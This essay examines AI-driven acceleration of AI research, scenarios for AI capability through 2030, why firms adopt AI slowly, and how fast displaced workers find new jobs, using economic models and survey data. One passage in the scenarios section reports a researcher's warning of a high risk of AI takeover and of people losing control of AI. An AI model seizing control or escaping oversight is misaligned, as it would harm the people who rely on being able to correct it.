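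The next requirement is that each improvement leads to another at least as big. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Wu (2026) expresses this with elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Better AI produces more research, which produces better algorithms, which produce better AI. Multiplying the elasticities around this loop gives the strength of the feedback. If the product is 0.7, a 10% improvement leads to another 7%, then 4.9%, and the gains shrink toward zero, adding up to about 33%. If the product is 1.1, the gains grow from 10% to 11% to 12.1%, and progress accelerates by itself.

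Wu roughly estimates from existing data that the feedback is below the self-sustaining level but strengthening. Below that level, AI research multiplies the effect of new chips and money but can't replace them, so progress slows when their growth slows. Above it, progress could keep accelerating even with no growth in spending, at least until ideas became much harder to find.

Finally, AI must get better at work in general as well as at AI research. Wu's model separates narrow capability, such as scoring well on AI companies' benchmarks, from broad capability at economically valuable tasks. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research isn't enough for superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at practically everything. A company could use AI to keep raising its models' test scores and still have models that struggle to manage a building site. This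 outcome seems less likely if automated researchers can also design better tests and gather new data, but both take time in the physical world.

### A doubling of speed at Anthropic

The best available test of this argument is METR's finding that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied data on unreleased models.

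The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

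Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, the finding was higher than forecasters expected. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR also saw no serious shortage of compute, data or ideas that would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, though it isn't confident about this because its view changed several times during the investigation.

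METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration is harder to defend than the acceleration itself. METR rules out training compute as an alternative explanation, since Anthropic's hasn't been growing any faster than before. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the compute used for experiments. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have a strong reason to buy them more chips to test their ideas on. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles the pace, and compute accounts for 45% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the real speed-up at less than half.

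The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have also argued, in reply to METR, that higher spending explains much of the acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee, reports similar doubts from researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and notes that people have long used AI to improve AI. If the sceptics are right, part of the speed-up will disappear when spending can no longer grow by 80% a year. If METR is right, most of it could survive, because the models would still be just as useful to researchers.

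Timing therefore matters a great deal, because if AI can do nearly all AI research before spending slows, it can use the last years of rapid growth in chips to look for ways to need fewer of them. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates Anthropic's internal data to near-full automation by the end of 2027. A simple model that Kwa published in February, listed in METR's *Notes*, gave 99% automation in about 2032, when the spending trend becomes impossible to sustain. Kwa's date is probably too late, because the model predates most of this year's evidence of acceleration. Todd's date depends on a short trend continuing through the hardest part of the work.

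People could also slow AI progress deliberately. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes a September essay in which Amodei urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic has said it would slow down or pause only if its closest rivals verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to help pace progress, Clark reports. Tadepalli's argument implies that such a policy could measure chips, which governments can count more easily than the ideas of AI researchers.

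### Four courses to 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), sets out four plausible courses for AI. Progress could stall, leaving AI in 2030 about as capable as when the stall began. It could slow, with models still improving each year but by less than they have recently. It could continue at the recent pace, or it could accelerate, most plausibly because AI speeds up AI research.

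The UK government's five scenarios fit three of these courses. Those of the Centre for Future Generations also cover the first:

| Course | UK government | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Stalling | None | Plateau |
| Slowing | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | None that fits closely |
| Continuing | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Big AI |
| Accelerating | Take-Off | Intelligence explosion |

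The UK set has two scenarios for each of the middle courses because the same capability can have very different effects. In Slow Burn, progress slows and employers remain cautious, so AI displaces few workers outside junior and routine roles. In Open Frontier, progress slows just as much, but cheap, freely available models spread widely and displace considerably more workers. AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In the first, people stay involved in most work and many new jobs appear. In the second, employers remove people from most tasks and much of the profit goes abroad. A labour ministry couldn't work out which of these to prepare for from a capability forecast alone.

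Even in the slowest UK scenarios, AI is much better in 2030 than in mid-2026. But some of the limits in those scenarios already look too low. At the bottom of the UK government's capability scale, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs alone. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three months after the scenarios came out. The Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario has proved even less accurate. In it, progress levels off by late 2026. That didn't happen, though a shortage of data or money could still cause a stall later.

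Some researchers see a high risk that people will lose control of AI if its capability follows one of the faster growth paths. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

All of these scenarios stop around 2030, just as the spending trend becomes hard to sustain, so any account of 2046 is an extension of them. AI's course in 2030 may also change later. Plateau ends with a huge final training run, which either disappoints and leaves progress flat or works and restarts it. The UK government's notes on the years to 2040 include a similar possibility for Slow Burn, in which researchers find a new kind of model after years of modest gains and surprise institutions that had stopped preparing.

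Even a long interruption might not change the outcome much. If the time horizon stopped growing from 2030 to 2035 and then went back to doubling every seven months, it would reach about 330,000 working years in 2046 instead of 125 million. Workers and governments would have five extra years to adjust, but they would face the same problem afterwards.

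## Why adoption lags behind capability

AI changes a job only when an employer puts it to use, which can happen years after a model first does the work well in a test. For example, when a driver reports a crash, a claims clerk at a car insurer looks up the policy, reads the police report, compares the garage's estimate with photographs of the damage, decides what to pay and explains the decision by phone. Current models can do most of these tasks, but not reliably, and the insurer also has to worry about its software, the law and its customers.

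### Getting it right every time

Suppose an AI settles 97 of every 100 insurance claims correctly. Nobody knows in advance which three are wrong, so a clerk must check all 100. If each check takes eight minutes at $30 an hour, it costs $4. If an unnoticed mistake costs the insurer $500 on average, checking pays for itself as long as the AI gets more than 0.8% of claims wrong ($4 / $500). The clerk would therefore still check every claim if the AI improved from 97% to 99% correct, but could stop if it reached 99.5%.

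Most benchmarks measure how well a model can perform but give little indication of how consistently it does so. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, with one original and three variants that differ in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

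The five best of the 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and 100% when only their best attempts counted. But when they had to answer every variant in a group correctly across repeated tries, they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, which means it made at least one error in about one group in 13.

The exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong. Scores have also improved within six months, according to Kelly (2026), *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. But small error rates add up in real work. If settling a claim takes ten steps and the AI gets each one right 97% of the time, it will finish only about 74% of claims without a mistake (0.97^10), assuming the mistakes are unrelated.

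Employers benefit from knowing where AI's mistakes cluster. About 73% of the wrong answers in the exam involved interpreting images, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. An insurer might reasonably let AI read policies on its own but keep a clerk to assess photographs of damage.

### Cost, law, software and customers

Reliable AI can also cost too much. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), found that operating costs had limited AI use for about 20% of respondents. Installation costs money too, and small firms have fewer customers to spread the cost over. If connecting an AI to a claims system costs $2 million, an insurer with a million claims a year spends $2 per claim in the first year, while one with 10,000 claims spends $200. In the survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion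 in revenue said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%.

Laws can keep people in jobs even after AI becomes cheaper. Many US states license the people who settle insurance claims. A California law in force since 2025 requires a doctor or another licensed professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. A driver whose claim is wrongly refused can sue the insurer whether a clerk or a program made the decision. The program's mistakes may cost more, because a program that misreads a clause affects everyone with the same policy, while a clerk's misreading affects only a few drivers.

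Some of the information the clerk uses isn't in any file an AI could read, such as the fact that one local garage always overcharges for paint. The rest may be scattered between an old policy database, an email inbox and another company's system. In a June 2026 survey of small-business workers, 47% named privacy or security as a barrier to using AI, and 41% said it was unclear how AI applied to their business (MHL News, *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*). Large firms have similar trouble. Accenture, a consultancy, found that firms install AI faster than they change their processes and often leave old IT systems in place (ITPro, *A striking finding this year is the gap*).

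Even a well-connected AI saves little until the firm reorganises around it. If an insurer's AI prepares a settlement in two minutes but a supervisor approves settlements only on Thursdays, the driver still waits until Thursday. To shorten the wait, the insurer has to decide which payments need no approval, find the supervisor other work, and rewrite the procedures that its auditors check. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the firms earning most from AI had redesigned their workflows instead of adding AI to existing ones, although well-run firms may be better both at redesigning workflows and at earning money from AI.

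Some customers also prefer to deal with a person, as someone who has just had a crash may well do. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 23% of small firms had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work, and that 14% now get paid to fix AI's output. Preferences can also favour AI. Small firms that frequently use AI estimated that they lose 7% of their revenue because customers use AI instead of paying them.

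### Electric motors took 40 years

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They reported in 2010 that countries had adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies had arrived sooner than older ones. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to warn that even the most powerful technologies can take decades to reshape an economy. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that, although poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon a technology arrived, they had been falling further behind in how much people used it.

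The switch to electricity in factories is a well-known example of slow adoption within one country. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1900, and took roughly two more decades to reach half. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s.

Factories were slow to benefit from electricity mostly because of their buildings. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines. The gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-story buildings. That usually required a new factory, and few owners wanted to replace an old one before it wore out. Similarly, an insurer that gives its clerks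 a chatbot but keeps its weekly approvals has added a new tool without reorganizing the work.

AI has spread far faster than electricity did. Four years after ChatGPT came out, more than a billion people use it every week, and they need only a phone or a browser to do so. Heavy use at work is growing more slowly.

### Who uses AI at work in late 2026

In 2023, 21% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, according to Gallup figures in The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed*. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that the share was 53% by the third quarter of 2026. Daily use rose from 12% in autumn 2025 to 16%. If daily use kept rising by four points a year, half of employees would use AI daily in 2035, although adoption often speeds up once a technology is common.

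Most surveys show the same contrast between trying AI and depending on it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 owners who had been through the bank's programme for small businesses. These owners are probably keener on new tools than most small-business owners.

| Who answered | Any use | Deeper use or results |
|---|---|---|
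| US employees (Gallup) | 53%, at least a few times a year | 16% use it daily |
| Firms in McKinsey's survey (Tinkoff and colleagues) | Nearly 90%, regularly in at least one function | 37% report any effect on profit |
| Small-business owners (The Tribune) | 86% | 15% have fully integrated it |
| Small-business workers (MHL News) | 50% | 6% of users automate workflows with little human involvement |

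The Census Bureau's figure, a quarter of US businesses, looks far too low beside these. It is also far below the 78% of US firms that use AI according to a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of about 6,000 executives, which the Japanese site @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes. The gap used to be easier to explain because the Census Bureau asked a narrower question. In late 2025, as Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* explains, it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. Around the end of that year it began asking about use in any business function, and the reported rate jumped. The figure of a quarter comes from the broader question, so part of the rise since 2025 is due to the new wording. The remaining gap probably comes mostly from who answers. The Census Bureau samples the whole economy, including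 many tiny businesses that executive surveys miss, and counts every business equally, whatever its size.

Firms' profits have changed less than their use of AI. The share of respondents who credit AI with any effect on their firm's profit is 37%, the same as last year, and only about 6% credit it with a significant effect of at least 5%. Yet 80% say AI has made them personally more productive. These results are compatible because when an insurer's clerk saves half an hour a day, the insurer's profit stays the same until it settles more claims or pays for fewer hours. Among small-business workers who save time with AI, 28% use some of that time to avoid overtime and 23% use some for breaks or personal tasks.

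The executives' survey found an even smaller effect. Of those surveyed, 89% saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity from 2023 to 2025, and the average gain over those three years was about 0.3%. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, according to Klement on Investing's *High hopes*, but 60% of firms still expected none. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, before this year's much stronger agents came out, so the next round will be a better test.

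Mint argued at the time that adoption was stalling. It cited a survey in which 12.1% of working-age adults used generative AI daily at work in August 2024 and 12.6% did a year later. Gallup's four-point rise since then comes from a different survey, but it suggests that the stall was temporary. Workers often adopt AI before their employers do. In small businesses, 19% of workers said that employees exploring on their own had mostly driven adoption, and 11% said the organisation had. Gallup has suggested that AI use may be outpacing the support managers give (Moore, 2026, *US workers are less engaged at their jobs than ever*).

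### The case that organisations set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then at Princeton, developed a general theory of these delays in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term allows for enormous effects. They expect AI's effects to take decades because they depend on several stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, and then people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. Exponential progress in methods therefore doesn't produce exponential growth in adoption.

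The need for safety slows adoption most where mistakes do the most harm. Prospect summarises two examples. AI for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, often failed when hospitals used it. Self-driving cars took far longer than their developers expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that slow adoption can also slow capability, because AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now needs to learn by doing. For example, an AI would become good at settling disputed insurance claims only after insurers let it settle some, but insurers hesitate to do that until it is good. The argument is weaker in fields such as mathematics and coding, where AI can practise without employers. *Lab vs. Life*, on the blog Second Thoughts, treats as a central question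 whether AI with fully general abilities could ever be developed in a laboratory alone.

Narayanan's other main example is radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists is now projected to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks, and doesn't think the growth is due to radiologists having some ability that AI lacks.

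Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the theory in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still expect "the speed of human and organizational change" to set the pace, but they criticise people who identify a bottleneck and stop there. If AI designs drugs quickly but clinical trials take years, they ask whether regulators could speed up the trials, for example by testing some drugs in computer simulations. On this view, the length of the lag depends partly on what institutions choose to do.

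Some people who expect much larger effects from AI accept part of this. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, agrees that adoption is slow, especially where safety matters, but argues that they use such points to play down AI's impact. Jack Clark of Anthropic told NPR (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*) that AI will get "really, really good" but "make its way into the economy more slowly" than people think. Karger and colleagues asked experts for economic forecasts under different rates of AI progress. The experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they expected highly capable AI to affect the economy differently, and less because they expected it at different times.

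### Agents and start-ups as a way around slow firms

Unlike earlier technologies such as the electric motor, AI agents can do part of the work of installing themselves. An insurer can ask an agent to write the software that connects its policy database to its inbox, and an agent that uses the same screens as a clerk may not even need that software. There is some evidence that agents have begun to do this work. Nearly a third of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build its own with coding agents.

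In the clerk's case, agents can make software cheaper and write down how the work gets done, but a state legislature still decides who may settle a claim, and drivers still decide whom they want to talk to. Reorganising a department is also an open-ended job, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on such jobs and its performance on tasks that are easy to check. In their own test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. If that gap closes, the case for a slow transition in office work will be much weaker, and the remaining delays will mostly be legal and social.

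Start-ups could also replace firms that won't change. A new insurer that used AI from its first day would have no old approval routines to abolish, and if it charged less, drivers would switch to it whether or not the old insurer adopted AI. Small firms whose revenue grew last year are about twice as likely to use AI often as those whose revenue stayed flat (57% against 29%), according to PYMNTS. The survey doesn't show whether AI caused the growth or growing firms had more money to spend on AI.

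How quickly start-ups could speed up adoption depends heavily on the industry. A new insurer needs a licence in every state where it sells, enough capital to pay claims after a bad winter, and years of data to set its prices. A new translation agency or design studio needs very little of this. Start-ups will therefore probably speed up adoption most in lightly regulated work that clients buy as a finished product. AI agents have also improved fastest on freelance projects of this kind.

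### What slow adoption does over twenty years

Suppose AI eventually lets the insurer run with half as many claims clerks. If a career lasts 40 years, about 2.5% of clerks retire each year. Over 20 years, the insurer could halve a department of 100 by not replacing people who retire, without dismissing anyone. If it made the same change in four years, retirements would cover only ten of the 50 lost jobs, and it would have to dismiss 40 people. The slower change would still make things harder for young people who would have become clerks and now need to find other work.

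Capability may keep growing while adoption stalls, rather than proceeding steadily as the gradual version assumes, and the eventual change would then be larger. In the checking example, the AI improves for years while the clerk keeps checking, until the error rate falls below 0.8% and the checks are no longer worth the money. Many insurers would be using the same few models, so they would reach that point at about the same time. A recession, a cheaper competitor or a change in licensing law could set off a similar rush.

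Video medical appointments spread suddenly in 2020. The technology had worked for years, but Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, paid for them only in narrow circumstances, and doctors and patients were used to meeting in person. When the pandemic came, Medicare relaxed its rules. Its patients had about 840,000 remote visits in 2019 and nearly 53 million in 2020, according to the US health department. The 2019 figures were a poor guide to what followed, and the low adoption figures for AI in late 2026 could be just as misleading, especially in occupations where people still do the work because of rules or habit rather than the quality of the AI.

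## How quickly displaced workers find other work

If employers adopted AI suddenly, many people would be looking for work at the same time. The harm to them would depend on how long they searched and what their next job paid.

### Lost tasks and new tasks

Displacement is the loss of a worker's job or tasks because a machine now does them. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and his fellow economist Pascual Restrepo contrasted it with reinstatement, in which new technology creates tasks for people. If an insurer's AI starts settling claims, clerks lose that work, but somebody has to audit the AI's decisions, answer appeals and watch for garages that have learned to fool it. If the AI does the work of 100 clerks and creates enough new work for 50 people, net displacement is 50 jobs. All 100 clerks may still have to look for work, because the insurer may prefer to hire auditors and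 lawyers for the new tasks.

Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose estimates Korinek and colleagues use, estimate that new tasks appeared in the United States about as fast as machines took over old ones between 1947 and 1987, but only about half as fast between 1987 and 2017. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations. About 17% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots when their employer promoted AI, compared with about 8% when it did not. The new tasks included reviewing the AI's output and writing rules for its use. They were mostly added to existing jobs, so they would do little for someone who had just lost a job. A more capable AI might also take over the reviewing.

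### Why the speed matters more than the total

The number of people out of work at any moment depends on how many lose their jobs each year and how long each of them searches. A clinic's waiting room fills up in the same way. If 12 patients arrive every hour and each waits half an hour, about six people are waiting at any time. For displaced workers, this gives a simple sum:

extra unemployment ≈ share of workers displaced per year × average search time in years

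The same calculation explains ordinary unemployment. In normal times, by Korinek and colleagues' figures, about 0.9% of US workers become unemployed each month and 23% of the unemployed find a job, so the average search takes about 4.3 months. Multiplying 0.9% by 4.3 gives 3.9%, close to the 3.8% of the labour force that they treat as normally between jobs.

If AI eventually forces 20% of workers into different work, and each needs nine months to find it, the rise in unemployment depends on how quickly the change happens. If it happens evenly over 20 years, 1% of workers move each year, and unemployment is 0.75 points higher than it would otherwise be (1% × 0.75 years). If it happens over four years, 5% move each year, and unemployment is 3.75 points higher. Starting from today's 4%, unemployment would stay below 5% in the slow transition and reach nearly 8% in the fast one.

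Nine months is a reasonable guess for how long displaced workers would take to find other work. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults, told them that a normal job search takes about three months, and asked how long someone displaced by AI would need to find a job in a new occupation. The median answer was about eight months. Eight months also fits Goldman's estimate for a fast transition. If 7% of workers lost their jobs over two years and took an average of eight months to find another, unemployment would be 2.3 points higher, within the 2 to 2.5 points that Joseph Briggs suggested.

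*Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may need new jobs within a decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. Eleven million is between 6% and 7% of US workers. If their moves were spread over ten years and each search took nine months, they would add about half a percentage point to the unemployment rate. If the moves all happened within three years, they would add about 1.6 points.

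These sums assume that the same number of people lose their jobs each year. If capability and adoption both keep growing exponentially, the flow might grow too. In the table, the share of workers displaced doubles every year until the total reaches 20%:

| Year | Displaced that year | Displaced so far | Extra unemployment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.5 |
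| 3 | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 4.8% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 5.1% | 9.8% | 3.8 |
| 6 | 10.2% | 20.0% | 7.6 |

About half of all the displacement happens in the last year. Starting from a much smaller flow and doubling for 20 years instead of six would hardly change that year, because the final doubling always contains about half of the total. The last figure is slightly too high, since many people who lose their jobs late in year six have barely started looking when the year ends. Tracking them month by month gives about 7 points. The first three years would look harmless, because an extra point of unemployment by year three is no more than a mild slowdown might cause. A government that waited for clear evidence would have perhaps two years left to act.

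Searches would probably take longer as well, since a payroll clerk finds new work more easily as the only one in town looking than as one of 300. If searches took 18 months instead of nine, every figure in the last column would double. Some people would also need retraining. By Ramírez and colleagues' estimate, only about one worker in seven could move into a growing job with little or no retraining, and about 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. A clerk who spends two years training as a nurse and doesn't look for work during that time would lower the participation rate but wouldn't be counted as unemployed.

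### Korinek and colleagues' model of the US to 2030

The calculation takes as given the number of displaced workers and how long they take to find work. Korinek and colleagues try to work out both from assumptions about AI. They divide workers into a cognitive group (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which makes up about 62% of workers, and everyone else, such as electricians, cooks and care assistants. They assume AI can do tasks only in the cognitive group.

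In the model, AI takes over some cognitive tasks and speeds up others, so firms need fewer cognitive workers. Where AI only speeds up a task, about half of the labour saved goes into doing more of it, because the task becomes cheaper and customers buy more. The other half is no longer needed there. Firms could keep everyone by paying less, but Korinek and colleagues assume that each year wages close only half of the gap to the level at which they would. Firms therefore stop replacing people who quit and lay off whoever is still surplus.

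Meanwhile the economy is getting richer, so people want more houses, meals and care, and the other occupations need more workers. They can't absorb everyone at once, partly because employers take time to advertise new jobs and partly because a software engineer needs time to become an electrician. Korinek and colleagues estimate that, in normal times, searching for work outside one's own group is only 17% as effective as searching inside it. They based this on US survey data for 2010–19, in which 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it in the other group, and 11% of unemployed workers from that group who found a job moved into cognitive work. They lower the 17% to about 8% in their middle scenario and 4% in their extreme one, because they expect switching to get harder when many people try it at once. These lower figures are assumptions, since AI hasn't yet displaced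 enough people for anyone to measure the effect.

Their three scenarios for the start of 2030 are:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
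| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first three rows show the net loss of work for people. In the modest scenario, AI does 2% of all work on its own and new tasks replace half of that, for a net loss of 1%. The same calculation gives a net loss of about 7% in the substantial scenario and 27% in the extreme one.

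In the substantial scenario, about 2.5% of all workers leave cognitive jobs by 2030, and most of them have found other work by then. In the extreme scenario, about 13% of the labour force leaves cognitive jobs in three and a half years, and overall unemployment reaches 11.9%, 8 points above normal, so most of those workers are still searching. That would be higher than annual US unemployment after the 2008 financial crisis, which peaked slightly below 10%, or in 2020, when it was about 8%. The country as a whole would be so much richer that a transfer of about 9% of GDP could keep cognitive workers' incomes at the level they would have had without AI.

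The 11.9% figure depends heavily on how fast wages fall. If cognitive wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, overall unemployment would be only 3.1%, but those wages would be 42% lower than without AI. If they closed only half of the gap to their fully adjusted level every seven years or so, they would end up about 3% higher than without AI, and unemployment would reach 15.2%. Office workers could therefore take large pay cuts even with almost full employment, and comparing forecasts by unemployment alone would miss this.

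Korinek and colleagues list many things their model leaves out, including business cycles, financial crises, politics and catastrophic risks from AI. An omission that matters especially for displaced workers is the wage penalty for starting again in a new occupation. Everyone within a group earns the same wage, so a 55-year-old accountant who becomes a bus driver immediately gets a bus driver's full pay. The model can therefore show how many people change jobs, but not what happens to any one of them afterwards.

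Economists who reviewed a draft of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* raised other objections, which the paper lists as still open. Some thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Several wanted a clearer statement that the model ignores spending on data centres, and more than one argued that AI might speed up technological progress more than the model allows. Anthropic, which published the model, accepts many of these points as limitations.

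The objection that could change the results most is that occupations exposed to AI might grow instead of shrinking. If AI halves the cost of a legal contract, people might buy three times as many contracts, and law firms would then need more lawyers. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a job market in which AI systems apply for vacancies alongside people. Unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points when AI cost 70% as much as a person, and by 9.2 points when it cost the same, because firms that hired AI at that cost couldn't lower their prices and so sold no more than before. In the second case, unemployment rose because people weren't hired, not because they lost jobs, so layoff statistics would miss it. This is a small simulation by one author, and the exact numbers mean little, but it is a good reason to doubt that cheaper AI always means fewer jobs.

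### Layoffs that cause more layoffs

Displaced workers also spend less, which Korinek and colleagues leave out. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that this drop in spending could lead firms to replace more workers than is good even for the firms themselves.

Suppose ten firms in an industry sell to one another's workers. A worker costs $100 a day and an AI can do the same job for $80, so replacing the worker saves $20. The worker used to spend half their wage on the industry's products, and after the layoff they recover only 30% of their lost income, through a new job or benefits. The industry therefore loses $35 a day in sales (half of the missing $70). The firm that laid the worker off loses only a tenth of that, $3.50, and the other nine lose the rest, so it comes out $16.50 ahead. But if all ten firms each replace a worker, each saves $20, loses $35 in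 sales and ends up $15 worse off. Holding back wouldn't help a firm, because it would still lose sales from its rivals' layoffs and would save nothing itself.

If the AI costs only $30, replacing some workers makes sense for the industry as a whole. But with the same spending figures, firms in a very competitive industry automate about twice as many tasks as would maximise their combined profits. A monopolist would not automate too much, because it would bear the whole loss of sales itself. Falling wages reduce the problem without removing it. More productive AI makes it worse, because each firm automates further in the hope of taking customers from the others.

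Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model one industry in one period, so their model leaves out layoffs spreading from industry to industry, which they argue would make the problem larger. How much larger depends on how many further layoffs each layoff causes. If 100 layoffs lead to 20 more through lost spending, those 20 lead to four more, and so on, the total is 125. If 100 lead to 50, the total is 200. If 100 lead to 100, the process never stops by itself. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models this process over time, with weak sales squeezing firms' profits and pushing them to adopt AI faster. In that model too, a lot of automation isn't enough by itself to cause a spiral. If new tasks for people appear quickly enough, they absorb both the original displacement and the extra displacement from weak demand.

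The basic version of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's argument assumes that firms' owners spend none of their savings in the industry. If they spend some there, the loss shrinks. AI companies are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, which pays builders and electricians, and central banks can cut interest rates when spending falls. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure sales in dollars, and they acknowledge that each dollar buys more when products get cheaper. They say the sign to look for is falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and that displacement hasn't yet reached the scale at which this would show.

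Their trap disappears if displaced workers recover all their income, and becomes a benefit if they find better-paid jobs. So the argument depends on how well people have done after losing their jobs, and there is a lot of evidence about that.

### Displaced workers before AI

The best-known study is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), in which Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left shrinking firms in the early 1980s. Years later, these workers still earned about 25% less than if they had kept their jobs. Even those who found work at a similar firm lost a lot. Someone who has spent 15 years at a steelworks knows its machines and customers, and may have worked up to a wage that no new employer would pay.

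Displaced workers lose more earnings when unemployment is high. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated that US men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs went on to lose the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings over the following two decades if unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. A fast transition to AI could therefore do more harm both by putting more people out of work at once and by roughly doubling the earnings each of them loses. Korinek and colleagues note that losses after re-employment are concentrated among people who change occupation, as displaced office workers in their model must.

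Imports from China displaced American factory workers quickly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that this competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. That is around 200,000 jobs a year, or somewhat over 0.1% of the country's workers. If each search for new work took nine months, simple multiplication would give only about a tenth of a point of extra unemployment, too little to notice in the national figures.

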